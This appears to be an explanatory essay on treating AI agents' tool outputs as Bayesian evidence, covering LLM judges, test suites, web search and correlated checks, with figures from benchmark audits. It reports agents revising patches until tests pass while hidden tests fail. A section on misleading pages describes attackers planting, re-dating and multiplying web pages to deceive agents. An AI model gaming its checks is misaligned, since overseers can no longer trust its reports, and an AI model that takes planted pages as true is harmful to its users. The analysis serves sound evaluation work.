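Suppose a judge reads the agent's patches with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, the values Lee and colleagues use in their simulations. If 300 of 1,000 patches are correct, the judge approves 270 of the correct ones and 210 of the 700 incorrect ones. The approval rate is 48%, and a developer who reported it as the agent's success rate would overstate the true rate of 30% by more than half.

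Known error rates make it possible to undo this. Let p be the approval rate and θ the true success rate. Approvals come from correct patches that the judge accepts and incorrect ones that it fails to reject:

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for disease surveys:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

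Here the corrected figure is (0.48 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60, or 0.30. Developers can report it and also use it as the prior for the agent's next patch. The denominator, known as Youden's J, measures how well the judge separates good work from bad. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. It also determines how much the judge shrinks the measured difference in a comparison. With a J of 0.60, a real improvement of 10 percentage points shows up as 6.

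The corrected rate is less certain than it looks, because the error rates are themselves estimates. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance, where n is the number of patches judged, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of incorrect and correct patches with human labels:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + θ² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁] / J²

With 1,000 judged patches and the labelled sample of 140 incorrect and 60 correct ones, the 95% interval runs from about 0.19 to 0.41. Roughly two thirds of the variance comes from uncertainty about the specificity. Judging a million more patches would barely narrow the interval, which would still extend about 0.10 either way.

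The 200 human labels alone would have given a more precise estimate. If 60 of 200 consecutive patches are correct, the interval for the success rate runs from about 0.24 to 0.36. Lee and colleagues also tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on which of two models gave the better answer. None was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than one from the same number of human labels used directly, although GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

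A judge is worthwhile when the developer can measure its error rates once and use them to correct the results of many later batches. The correction remains valid as long as the judge's error rate on correct work and its error rate on incorrect work each stay the same across batches, even if the share of correct answers changes.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example where that condition fails. Mistral Large judged answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions. Its J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so it barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting them with one shared set of error rates put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The correction increased the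 error because it divides by J, and a small J magnifies any mismatch between the shared error rates and each model's own. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points.

Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each model under comparison, with intervals, and making a weaker claim when J is low or differs between models. A corrected success rate above 100% is another warning sign. If the judge above approved 95% of a new batch, the formula would give a success rate of 108%. If that batch is large, the error rates must not apply to it.

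A judge's accuracy also depends on the kind of mistake it has to catch. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on choosing between a sound answer and a flawed one. On a set of difficult pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate overall, at 89.7%, but it scored only 59.2% when the flaw was a missing qualification. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 80.5% overall but did 11 points better than Sonnet on missing qualifications. A developer who chose a judge by overall accuracy would therefore pick the wrong one for an agent that tends to leave out qualifications.

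### What fixed error rates leave out

A single likelihood ratio for "the search supports the claim" gives the same weight to a regulator's notice and an anonymous forum post. A language model reading both can easily distinguish them, so it seems unreasonable to replace its reading with an average over all searches.

The average is only a starting point, though, because the ratio can depend on features of the case. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, estimated how the cervical smear test's sensitivity, specificity and likelihood ratios varied with the patient and the setting. They applied logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from several factors, to data on 1,781 women. For a search tool, the factors might be the type of website, the age of the page and whether the page states the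 claim outright.

Papamarkou and colleagues go further and suggest training a model on past returns and outcomes to estimate the probability that the claim is true given the whole message. Dividing by the prior turns this estimate back into evidence. In terms of odds,

likelihood ratio = (odds given the return) / (odds before the return, in the training data)

Suppose such a model was trained on patches of which 30% were correct. From a test log, including which tests ran and what warnings appeared, it estimates a probability of 0.80 that a patch is correct. Dividing the odds of 4 by the prior odds of 0.43 gives a likelihood ratio of 9.3. On the harder bugs, where only 3% of patches are correct, the same log would raise the probability to 0.22. An agent that used the 0.80 directly on these bugs would be badly overconfident, because that estimate includes the 30% prior from training.

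This answers most of the objection, provided the model is well calibrated, so that, for example, about 80% of the patches it scores at 0.80 are correct. The developer has to check this on cases the model hasn't seen. The approach also needs far more labelled data than a two-by-two table, and it is least reliable for unusual text, where a careful reading would be most valuable. If someone has written a page specifically to mislead the agent, data from similar-looking past pages may not help at all in judging it.

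A harder objection to answer is that error rates describe a group of cases, and an agent's question may not belong to any obvious group. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* points out that even in medicine, "the proportion of people with the disease who test positive" is incomplete until someone specifies which people. Suppose an agent searches for whether last week's amendment to a tax law applies to a company with an unusual structure. This is a web search, a legal search, a search about recent events and a search answered by an accountant's blog, and the tool's accuracy probably differs between these groups. The narrowest group fits the question best, but it contains only that one case, which is too few to estimate an error rate.

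A calibrated model removes the need to choose one group by hand, because it learns from many overlapping ones. The problem remains, though, because the model's calibration is also an average over a collection of past questions that someone chose. A more modest response is to try several plausible groups and see whether the choice matters. If they give likelihood ratios between 2 and 10, a claim with a prior of 0.50 rises to between 0.67 and 0.91. The choice of group then makes no difference to an agent that needs 0.60 to proceed, since every group puts the claim above that threshold, or to one that needs 0.95, since none does.

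When the decision would change from one end of the range to the other, the data don't determine which group to use. Many one-off questions also never get a definite answer and so never enter the labelled data, which means a tool's accuracy is measured disproportionately on questions that were easy to settle. The agent still has to give the tool's output some weight. A rough ratio with a wide range makes that weight explicit, but nobody has shown that it is more accurate than the model's own judgment for such questions.

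## What a code run and a web search can show

An agent that runs its test suite and reads "200 passed" could draw three conclusions: the program ran, the output is what the program computes, and the patch fixes the reported bug. The run nearly settles the first two, but it is much weaker evidence for the third. A web search is harder to interpret because the results depend on the agent's query and the search engine's ranking, so every search is in effect a new test.

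### What a code run settles

A working interpreter almost never miscalculates, so mistakes about what a program did mostly come from the software around it. SWE-bench is a benchmark that uses real bug reports from GitHub and checks an agent's patches with tests from the developers' own fixes. Lite and Verified are selections of 300 and 500 of its tasks. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, found that the benchmark's software misread some test results in its logs. For instance, it could mistake a description for a test's name when an entry ran over two lines. Correcting the software showed that 64 patches recorded as passing on Lite, and 79 on Verified, were wrong. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, describe an older setup in which a patched PHP interpreter was used in judging its own tests.

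An agent can rule out most such errors by checking which tests ran and on which copy of the code. The third claim needs other evidence. Suppose a user asks for a company's average monthly revenue and the agent's program averages the wrong column. The output accurately reports what the program computed, so running it again will produce the same wrong number.

### Wrong patches that pass

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, examined HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks with about 10 tests each. One task asks for the common elements of two lists in sorted order. ChatGPT's program passed every test even though it converted the sorted elements to a set, which doesn't keep the order. When the researchers raised the average number of tests per task to 764, the largest drop in pass rate among 26 models was between 19% and 29%, depending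 on how many attempts counted.

Larger projects have the same problem. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 passing patches that three agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed in their fix. Running all of each project's tests exposed 68 wrong patches. A language model then wrote more tests to compare the patches with the developers' fixes, and 260 behaved differently. A difference isn't necessarily an error, so the researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 right, and couldn't decide about the other 51.

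Researchers estimated that 11% of the passing patches were wrong. They assumed that 22/77 of the 260 divergent patches, or about 74, were wrong, and added 23 patches that showed no divergence but that the project tests had caught. They counted every undecided patch as right. If all the undecided patches were wrong, the share would be 31%.

Other audits found higher rates, partly because they covered different patches. Yu and colleagues found that 28% of the passing patches on Lite and 16% on Verified were wrong, but they counted only patches for the 49 task entries whose tests they had already found too weak. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests for Verified by covering more of the changed code and writing plausible wrong patches for the new tests to catch. According to Wu and colleagues, the new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches, or 20%. Some of the rejected patches may be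 correct, because the first version of the new tests depended on incidental details of the developers' fix in 53 of the 500 tasks.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited SWE-Gym, a collection of similar tasks for training agents. They counted a passing patch as wrong only if two language models judged it incorrect and a script showed that it broke something that had worked before. Of 1,854 passing patches from a small model, 26% were wrong by this rule and another 37% were undetermined. Two of the researchers checked 15 of the patches counted as wrong; one agreed on 10 and the other on 12. The rule also misses patches that fix only part of the bug, so the 26% could be too high or too low.

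The same audit shows that a suite's specificity can vary widely between tasks. On tasks where all eight of the model's attempts passed, at least 19% of the distinct patches were wrong, and the tests caught none of them. If all of an agent's attempts pass, the task may be easy or the suite may be weak.

These shares cover only patches that passed, so subtracting any of them from 1 gives a positive predictive value, not a specificity. For the three agents on Verified, one can still calculate an upper limit on the specificity. If each agent submitted a patch for all 500 issues, 623 of the 1,500 patches failed. If every failing patch was wrong, the specificity was 623/(623 + 97), or 0.87. Using the 31% figure instead gives 0.70. Correct patches among the failures would lower both numbers. If a third of the failures were correct, the 0.87 would become 0.81, and the sensitivity would be 0.79.

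### Right patches that fail

Many tests reject correct patches. OpenAI's engineers reviewed 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59% of them (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails.

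Zhang and colleagues found that 55% of 2,001 SWE-Gym tasks have a test that rejects some correct fix. In their sample of original training tasks, this was true of 74% of the tasks the small model never solved and 20% of those it sometimes solved. When they added the missing requirement to some task descriptions, the model succeeded in an average of 2.1 more of its eight attempts per task, while its results on unchanged tasks stayed the same. For one task, adding a single sentence raised the number of successful attempts from zero to seven.

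These figures count tasks, but sensitivity is the share of correct patches that pass the tests. A flawed test might reject every correct patch or only an unusual one. If correct patches were spread evenly over the SWE-Gym tasks, sensitivity would be 0.45 with flawed tests that rejected all of them, and about 0.95 with flawed tests that rejected one in ten. OpenAI's sample also has the problem that it came from tasks a model often failed, where flawed tests are likely to be more common. A broader OpenAI audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken. That figure combines tests that are too strict with tests that are too lenient, so neither error rate can be calculated from it.

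Sensitivity can also depend on which agent wrote the patch. GPT-5.2 solved 31 Verified tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't clearly specify, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. A model without that memory could write an equally good patch and still fail the tests.

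These rates may not apply to an agent's everyday test suite, because the benchmarks hide their tests from the agent. An agent that can read the tests will see that it needs a function called `get_annotation`.

### Suites with both error rates

Programming contests provide better data, because their websites keep large numbers of submissions already marked correct or incorrect. *CodeContests-O* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used about 11 million of these submissions to measure several collections of tests. VentureBeat's article *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports figures for two benchmarks of larger tasks. To produce these figures, the company Datacurve had 10 model configurations attempt 30 tasks from each benchmark three times, and used a language model as the reference standard. The likelihood ratios and posteriors below follow from the published rates.

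| Tests | Sensitivity | Specificity | Likelihood ratio, pass | Likelihood ratio, fail | Posterior after a pass, prior 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 0.85 | 0.82 | 4.6 | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| CodeContests+ (largest version) | 0.84 | 0.89 | 7.9 | 0.18 | 0.77 |
| HardTests | 0.68 | 0.89 | 6.3 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| CodeContests-O | 0.89 | 0.91 | 9.8 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.76 | 0.92 | 8.9 | 0.26 | 0.79 |
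| DeepSWE | 0.99 | 0.997 | 330 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The CodeContests figures are close to the invented ones in the patch example, so it is plausible that a third of the patches that pass a suite would be wrong. However, the contest figures are averages over problems, and the programs are short and written by people. Cai and colleagues also refined their own suite, CodeContests-O, using the same pool of submissions they later used to evaluate it, so its results are probably too favorable.

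Adding tests to a suite usually raises its specificity and lowers its sensitivity, because a program has to pass all of them. From the smallest to the largest version of CodeContests+, the average number of tests per problem rose from 25 to 97, specificity rose from 0.86 to 0.89, and sensitivity fell from 0.86 to 0.84. A valid test should never reject a correct program, so *CodeContests+* (2025) treats low sensitivity as a sign of faulty tests and low specificity as a sign of thin coverage. One common fault is accepting only one output when several are correct. Cai and colleagues corrected this by using a program to check whether an answer is valid, instead of comparing it with one expected text. This raised sensitivity and slightly lowered specificity.

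The figures for SWE-Bench Pro and DeepSWE call for more caution. VentureBeat writes that SWE-Bench Pro accepted wrong patches "8.5% of the time" and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. The table is based on reading 8.5% as a share of the wrong patches and 24% as a share of the correct ones. If both are shares of all attempts, and half of the attempts passed, the sensitivity would be 0.63, the specificity 0.75, and the likelihood ratio of a pass 2.6 instead of 8.9.

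DeepSWE's near-perfect specificity also depends on which wrong patches are tested. *Veritas* (2026) took the reference patch for each of 106 DeepSWE tasks and removed one block of changes at a time. On 36 of the tasks, at least one of these incomplete patches still received full marks. This result is consistent with Datacurve's figure of 0.997, since agents may seldom make that mistake. But a developer whose agent often leaves fixes unfinished should expect a lower specificity.

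Errors in the reference standard also affect these measurements. Wu and colleagues report a study of 638 Java patches from automatic repair programs, which other researchers had labelled correct or wrong. New tests rejected 274 of the 381 patches labelled wrong and 16 of the 257 labelled correct. Inspection showed that 10 of those 16 were wrong. Relabelling those 10 as wrong raises the sensitivity from 0.94 to 0.98 and leaves the specificity at about 0.73. People also disagree about whether a patch is correct. In another study, five developers judged each of 189 patches, and all five agreed on only 62% of them.

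### Tests that the agent writes or works toward

An agent often has no tests for a new bug and writes its own. A natural check is whether a new test fails before the developers' fix and passes after it. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) also tries each set of tests on many correct and incorrect patches for the same issue. Wu and colleagues report that the best configuration passed the natural check on 59% of 619 tasks, but its tests also accepted every sampled correct patch and rejected every incorrect one on only 9%. The second standard is very strict, because a single misjudged patch counts as a failure, but the results show that passing the first check doesn't make a test accurate.

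A pass is also weaker evidence if the agent has revised its patch until the tests passed. In one experiment that Wu and colleagues review, 229 patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed a set of generated tests, but 50 of these failed the benchmark's hidden tests. After the agent used the generated tests to revise its patches, 251 passed them, but 64 of these failed the hidden tests. The number of passing patches rose by 22, and the number of those that failed the hidden tests rose by 14. For GPT-4o, the increases were 22 and 13. Hidden tests are sometimes wrong too, but these results suggest that a pass after several rounds of revision deserves a lower likelihood ratio than a pass at the first attempt.

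### Why a search has no fixed likelihood ratio

A test suite runs the same tests on every patch. A search depends on the query, so its likelihood ratio has to include the query. If q is the query, R the pages that come back and C the claim, then

likelihood ratio = P(R | C, q) / P(R | not C, q)

Both probabilities are hard to estimate. The agent words the query differently each time, and the search engine selects and ranks pages by methods the agent can't see. These methods mostly measure how well a page fits the query, not whether it is true, so a page that repeats a popular mistake in the query's words can rank first.

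A search engine returns results for nearly every query. A search for "is this library function safe to use in parallel" is about as likely to return ten results if the function is safe as if it isn't, so the existence of results has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The evidence is in the pages' contents, and the agent has to decide which pages address the claim.

### How the wording of a query changes the odds

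Suppose the agent's patch calls a library function in parallel, which works only if the function is safe to use that way. The agent gives the claim that the function is safe a prior of 0.30, then searches the web. It treats the search as positive if at least one of ten results supports the claim. All the numbers here are invented.

If the claim is true, the search finds a supporting page 95% of the time. If the claim is false, a few pages will still support it by mistake. A neutral query ("is this function safe in parallel?") returns pages of which 2% make that mistake. A query worded to confirm the claim ("this function is safe in parallel") favors pages containing those words, and 10% of its results are mistaken. If the pages err independently, the chance that at least one of ten supports the false claim is

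- 1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 0.18 for the neutral query
- 1 − 0.90¹⁰ = 0.65 for the confirming query

An agent can do similar damage by rewording a neutral query until it finds support. If five neutral searches return 50 different pages in total, there is a 64% chance that at least one page is mistaken.

| Search | Sensitivity | Specificity | Likelihood ratio, positive | Posterior, prior 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
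| One neutral query | 0.95 | 0.82 | 5.2 | 0.69 |
| One confirming query | 0.95 | 0.35 | 1.5 | 0.38 |
| Up to five neutral queries, stopping at the first support | 0.95 | 0.36 | 1.5 | 0.39 |

The supporting page may be identical in all three cases, but the cases differ in how easily the agent would have found such a page if the claim were false. An agent that keeps the page but discards the queries therefore loses information it needs to weigh the page. A controller can help by recording every query, including the unsuccessful ones, and by using a fixed neutral template whose error rates a developer can measure.

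Requiring two supporting pages instead of one also helps, raising the confirming query's specificity from 0.35 to 0.74 in this example. The gain will be smaller in practice because web pages often copy one another.

### When finding nothing is evidence

A search that finds no support counts against a claim only to the extent that a true claim would have left something to find. Let t be the probability that a true claim has left a trace on the web, and f the probability that the search finds the trace if it exists. If false claims almost never have supporting pages, the likelihood ratio of finding nothing is approximately

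1 − t × f

Suppose the claim is that a library has a known security flaw, again with a prior of 0.30. For a very popular library, t might be 0.95 and f 0.90. The ratio is then 0.15, and finding nothing lowers the probability to 0.06. For a plug-in with a few dozen users, t might be 0.10, with f unchanged. The ratio is then 0.91, and finding nothing lowers the probability only to 0.28.

A poor query weakens the evidence in the same way. If f falls to 0.30 for the popular library, finding nothing lowers the probability only to 0.23. Better searching can raise f but not t. Even with a perfect search, an empty result has a ratio of 1 − t, so when t is 0.95, no number of empty searches can divide the odds by more than 20. Recent events are especially hard to check because t may be low for a few hours or days after something happens, and the engine may not yet have indexed the first reports.

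### Measured results for search

A plain accuracy score for search-based answers, such as the 94% that models reached with correct search results in the experiment by Yang and colleagues, gives neither sensitivity nor specificity. Questions such as "Who is the German chancellor?" always have a true answer, so they provide no false claims for measuring specificity. To measure both, a developer would need a mix of true and false claims and would have to let the agent write its own search queries.

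In *TimeSeek*, Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026) had 10 models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, forecast 150 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on future events. Each model forecast each question at five points between the question's opening and closing, once with web search and once without. The software excluded pages dated after the forecast, and the models never saw the market price.

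The study scores each forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 or 0. A forecast of 0.70 for an event that happens scores 0.09. The average over many forecasts is the *Brier score*, where lower is better. The study then compares the model with the market:

skill = 1 − (model's Brier score / market's Brier score)

Skill is 0 if the model does as well as the market price and negative if it does worse. Search raised every model's overall skill, but the effect differed greatly between subjects.

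| Subject | Models that search helped | Average change in skill |
|---|---|---|
| Macroeconomics | 10 of 10 | +0.96 |
| Sports | 10 of 10 | +0.39 |
| Financial markets | 5 of 10 | +0.07 |
| Science and technology | 4 of 10 | −0.03 |
| Politics | 3 of 10 | −0.08 |

GPT-5.2 had the largest loss, in politics. Its skill was −0.005 without search, almost level with the market, and −0.484 with search, meaning its Brier score was 48% worse than the market's.

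Each subject has only 30 questions, and the study gives no margins of error. All the models answered the same 30, so one surprising election could have lowered several models' scores at once. The gains in macroeconomics and sports are large and consistent enough to take seriously, but the average losses in politics and science could easily be due to chance.

If the losses are real, a lack of useful pages can't fully explain them. A forecaster that judges likelihoods accurately would give an uninformative page a likelihood ratio of 1 and keep its forecast, so in theory it should not expect to do worse by reading more. Search can make forecasts systematically worse only if the model gives pages the wrong weight, which would fit the over-reaction to new data in the biochemical experiments.

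Search helped most just before a question closed, when it raised every model's skill by at least 0.7, perhaps because the answer was partly public by then. Even then, all 10 models were well behind the market. Search lowered skill in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and time. Claude Opus 4.5 did best on forecasts for which it ran four to seven searches and worse when it ran more, but that may be because it searched more on harder questions.

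### Pages written to mislead

People who want an agent to believe something false can write pages for it to find, whereas a blood sample doesn't change in response to the laboratory's methods. The search tool's specificity therefore depends on who would gain from the false claim and how much effort they make.

Let u be the ordinary rate of false positives, and a the probability that, when the claim is false, somebody has planted a page that the agent finds and believes. If the two are independent, the false-positive rate becomes

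u + (1 − u) × a

For the neutral query above, u is 0.18. If a is 0.05, the likelihood ratio of a positive search falls from 5.2 to 4.3, which makes little difference. If a is 0.50, it falls to 1.6. If a is 1, every false claim has a convincing page supporting it, and a positive search no longer supports the claim.

A developer who measures specificity on everyday questions will mostly measure u. The value of a is likely to be highest for claims that involve money, reputation or access to a system, where mistakes often do the most harm. It also changes as attackers adapt to the agent. If the agent trusts recent pages, an attacker can change the date, and if it counts how many pages agree, the attacker can publish more of them. A clue that distinguished true claims from false ones in last year's data can therefore stop doing so once people know that agents rely on it.

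The best protection is evidence that would be hard to produce if the claim were false. An attacker can publish twenty blog posts more easily than they can alter an entry in an official company register. For the library function, the agent could read the source code in the project's own repository, or run the function many times in parallel and look for errors. A clean run wouldn't prove the function is safe, because such errors can be rare, but the author of a misleading web page couldn't influence the result.

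## Combining several tool returns

Agents seldom rely on a single tool return. A coding agent might run a test suite, ask a second model to review the patch and search for known problems with a library. For two returns R₁ and R₂, the updating rule becomes

posterior odds = prior odds × [P(R₁ | C) / P(R₁ | not C)] × [P(R₂ | C, R₁) / P(R₂ | not C, R₁)]

This is the earlier rule applied twice, with the posterior from the first return serving as the prior for the second, so it holds for any pair of returns. The last factor is the difficult one because it depends on how the second tool behaves when the first has already given a particular return. If the returns are conditionally independent, that factor doesn't depend on R₁ and equals the second tool's ordinary likelihood ratio, so the agent can multiply the two ratios.

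Suppose the patch passes its test suite and then passes a second suite with the same error rates. If the two suites are conditionally independent, the odds rise to 0.43 × 4.5 × 4.5, or 8.7, and the probability that the patch is correct rises from 0.66 after one pass to 0.90 after two. If the agent instead reruns the first suite, and that suite always gives the same result for the same patch, a second pass is certain whether or not the patch is correct. The second factor of 4.5 is then replaced by 1, and the probability stays at 0.66.

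Conditionally independent results can still be correlated overall. The second suite passes 41% of all patches but 66% of those that passed the first, only because a larger share of those are correct. Multiplication gives a wrong answer only if the results are still correlated within the correct patches or within the incorrect ones.

### Two suites that share mistakes

Most pairs of tools fall somewhere between a rerun and full independence. To calculate the posterior for such a pair, write X₁ and X₂ for the two results, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The product X₁X₂ is 1 only if both suites pass, so its average is the probability of two passes. The *covariance* of X₁ and X₂ is this average minus the product of their separate averages. Among correct patches, the separate averages are the sensitivities, and among incorrect ones they are the false-pass rates. Rearranging gives

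- P(both pass | correct) = sens₁ × sens₂ + cov(correct)
- P(both pass | incorrect) = (1 − spec₁) × (1 − spec₂) + cov(incorrect)

Covariance between two test suites does not change the share of patches that each suite passes. A positive covariance therefore raises the probabilities of two passes and of two failures by the same amount, and lowers the probability of each mixed result by that amount, as the equations in *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* show.

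Suppose the covariance is 0.05 among correct patches and 0.08 among incorrect ones. The probability of two passes is then 0.81 + 0.05 for a correct patch and 0.04 + 0.08 for an incorrect one.

| Results | Correct patches | Incorrect patches | Likelihood ratio | Posterior | Posterior if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two passes | 0.86 | 0.12 | 7.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| A pass and a failure (each order) | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
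| Two failures | 0.06 | 0.72 | 0.083 | 0.03 | 0.007 |

The second pass now multiplies the odds that the patch is correct by only 1.6, because 60% of the incorrect patches that passed the first suite also pass the second. If the suites were independent, only 20% would.

These covariances correspond to correlations of 0.56 and 0.50, which are realistic for a repeated test. In *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) analyzed data from patients who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. The correlation between the two results was 0.67 among the 10 patients with cancer and 0.48 among the 1,299 without it.

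Developers often won't know the covariances, but they can work out their limits. Two suites can't both pass a patch more often than either one passes it, so here the covariance is at most 0.09 among correct patches and 0.16 among incorrect ones. Fanshawe and colleagues recommend checking how much the posterior changes across the possible covariances. If neither covariance is negative, the posterior after two passes lies between 0.63 and 0.91. At the lower end, the second pass slightly reduces the probability that the patch is correct, because every incorrect patch that passed the first suite also passes the second, while a tenth of the correct ones fail it. If an agent needs a probability of 0.95, passing both suites isn't enough under any of these assumptions.

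Counting how often two test suites disagree is a rough check for dependence that requires no labels. With these error rates and a prior of 0.30, independent suites would disagree on about 28% of patches, and the dependent ones on about 14%. But the count can't be used to determine whether the suites share false passes or false failures.

### Copied pages, shared specifications and repeated prompts

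On the web, dependence often comes from copying. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) found that 18.9% of a sample of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 had a near-duplicate at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection and missed many of the originals. In a labelled sample of 150 matching pairs, 123 were real copies, mostly news-agency stories or articles shared between newspapers with the same owner. Three copies of the same story therefore give an agent only one independent report.

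Two checks can also be wrong for the same reason. *Execution-Anchored Hallucination Calibration Reranking for Verilog Code Generation* (2026) studied programs that describe hardware circuits. One check generated tests from the written requirement, and the other used reasoning about the candidate programs. On 533 tasks with both correct and incorrect candidates, the tests favored an incorrect program 38% of the time and the reasoning check did so 25% of the time. Both were wrong on 16.1% of tasks, compared with the 9.4% expected if their mistakes were independent. Both checks depend on the same requirement, so if it doesn't specify how a circuit should reset, both can rely on the same wrong guess. Similarly, if an agent misreads a bug report and then writes both the patch and its tests, the tests may pass even though the patch is wrong.

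Asking one model several times adds even less. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026), a small Claude model estimated a fictional company's revenue from a short, slightly inaccurate memo. When Bara combined 32 readings of one memo as if they were independent, the 95% intervals contained the true revenue only 26% of the time, compared with 94% for a single reading. The model tended to repeat its mistakes (the correlation between its reading errors was 0.72), and no number of readings could remove the memo's own error.

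A standard formula expresses this as an *effective number* of independent returns. If n returns have equally variable errors and every pair has a correlation of ρ,

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

Bara's estimates imply a ρ of about 0.81 once the memo's error is included, so the 32 readings gave about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. As n grows, the effective number rises toward an upper limit of 1/ρ. The formula is exact for averaging numbers with normally distributed errors, but only approximate for yes-or-no results.

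### Correlated errors between models

Using different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models on one set of 12,032 multiple-choice questions and 71 models on another set of 14,042. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time in the first set and 60% in the second. If they had picked among the wrong options at random, they would have agreed 13% and 33% of the time. Models from the same company were more likely to make the same errors, and so were more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

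Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so this agreement doesn't prove that the models learned the same mistakes from shared training data. The cause of the agreement hardly matters to an agent weighing two answers. But the measure leaves out how often two models are wrong on the same question, which can matter more. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right and agree on an answer. If their errors are independent and random, the answer is right with a probability of 0.98. If they choose the same wrong option 60% of the time when both are wrong, the probability is 0.96. If their errors also have a correlation of 0.5 across questions, it falls to 0.91.

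Adding judges to a panel soon brings little benefit. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt as judges to check product data. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, which makes the panel worth about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so a new family adds more than a new prompt. In the nine-judge study, Kohli found a similar ceiling of about 2.6 votes, and the last four judges added only 0.22 of a vote.

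A panel with a low effective number can still be more accurate than any of its members, as the SynthAVE panel was. But on Kohli's three datasets, the panel beat the best single judge only once, by 0.2 percentage points. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best model alone scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A simple majority also counts the weakest model's vote as much as the best model's.

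When checks share a blind spot, there is a limit to how far passing more of them can raise the probability that a patch is correct. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models the chance of a false pass, α, as varying from one piece of work to the next. The probability that k checks all pass an incorrect patch is then the average of αᵏ. Suppose the checks never reject a correct patch and each passes 20% of incorrect ones, but a tenth of the incorrect patches contain a kind of bug that no check catches. One pass has a likelihood ratio of 5 and two have a ratio of 9, but the ratio can't exceed 10 however many checks pass. From a prior of 0.30, the probability can't rise above 0.81. If the checks were independent, three passes would raise it to 0.98.

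### How models weigh repeated evidence

Metales and colleagues also tested whether language models treat copies as confirmation. They gave four models 80 false claims about invented people, along with reports from invented outlets, and asked whether each claim was true. The table shows how often the models accepted these claims.

| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three reports, different wording | Three identical reports, with a note that they are one source |
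|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| Phi-4 | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

The two smaller models counted copies as extra evidence and ignored the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note but gave three copies of a report less weight than one, when they should count the same. The forced choice between true and false explains part of this. When the model could answer "unsure", it did so for every claim with the note and for 89% of claims with a single report.

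These models are old, but a newer one made a similar mistake in a more realistic setting. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 medical claims with an initial study and then a second paper, which reported either a separate trial or another analysis of the same one. On three claims, the model picked out the separate trial in all 10 attempts when asked directly. But when it weighed the evidence in a fresh conversation, it labelled the second paper from the same trial as independent corroboration in all 5 attempts. On two later claims, an instruction to group papers by trial cut this error from 4 attempts in 5 to none, and the model still gave credit to the separate trial. Five claims are a small sample, and repeated attempts at the same claim add little to it.

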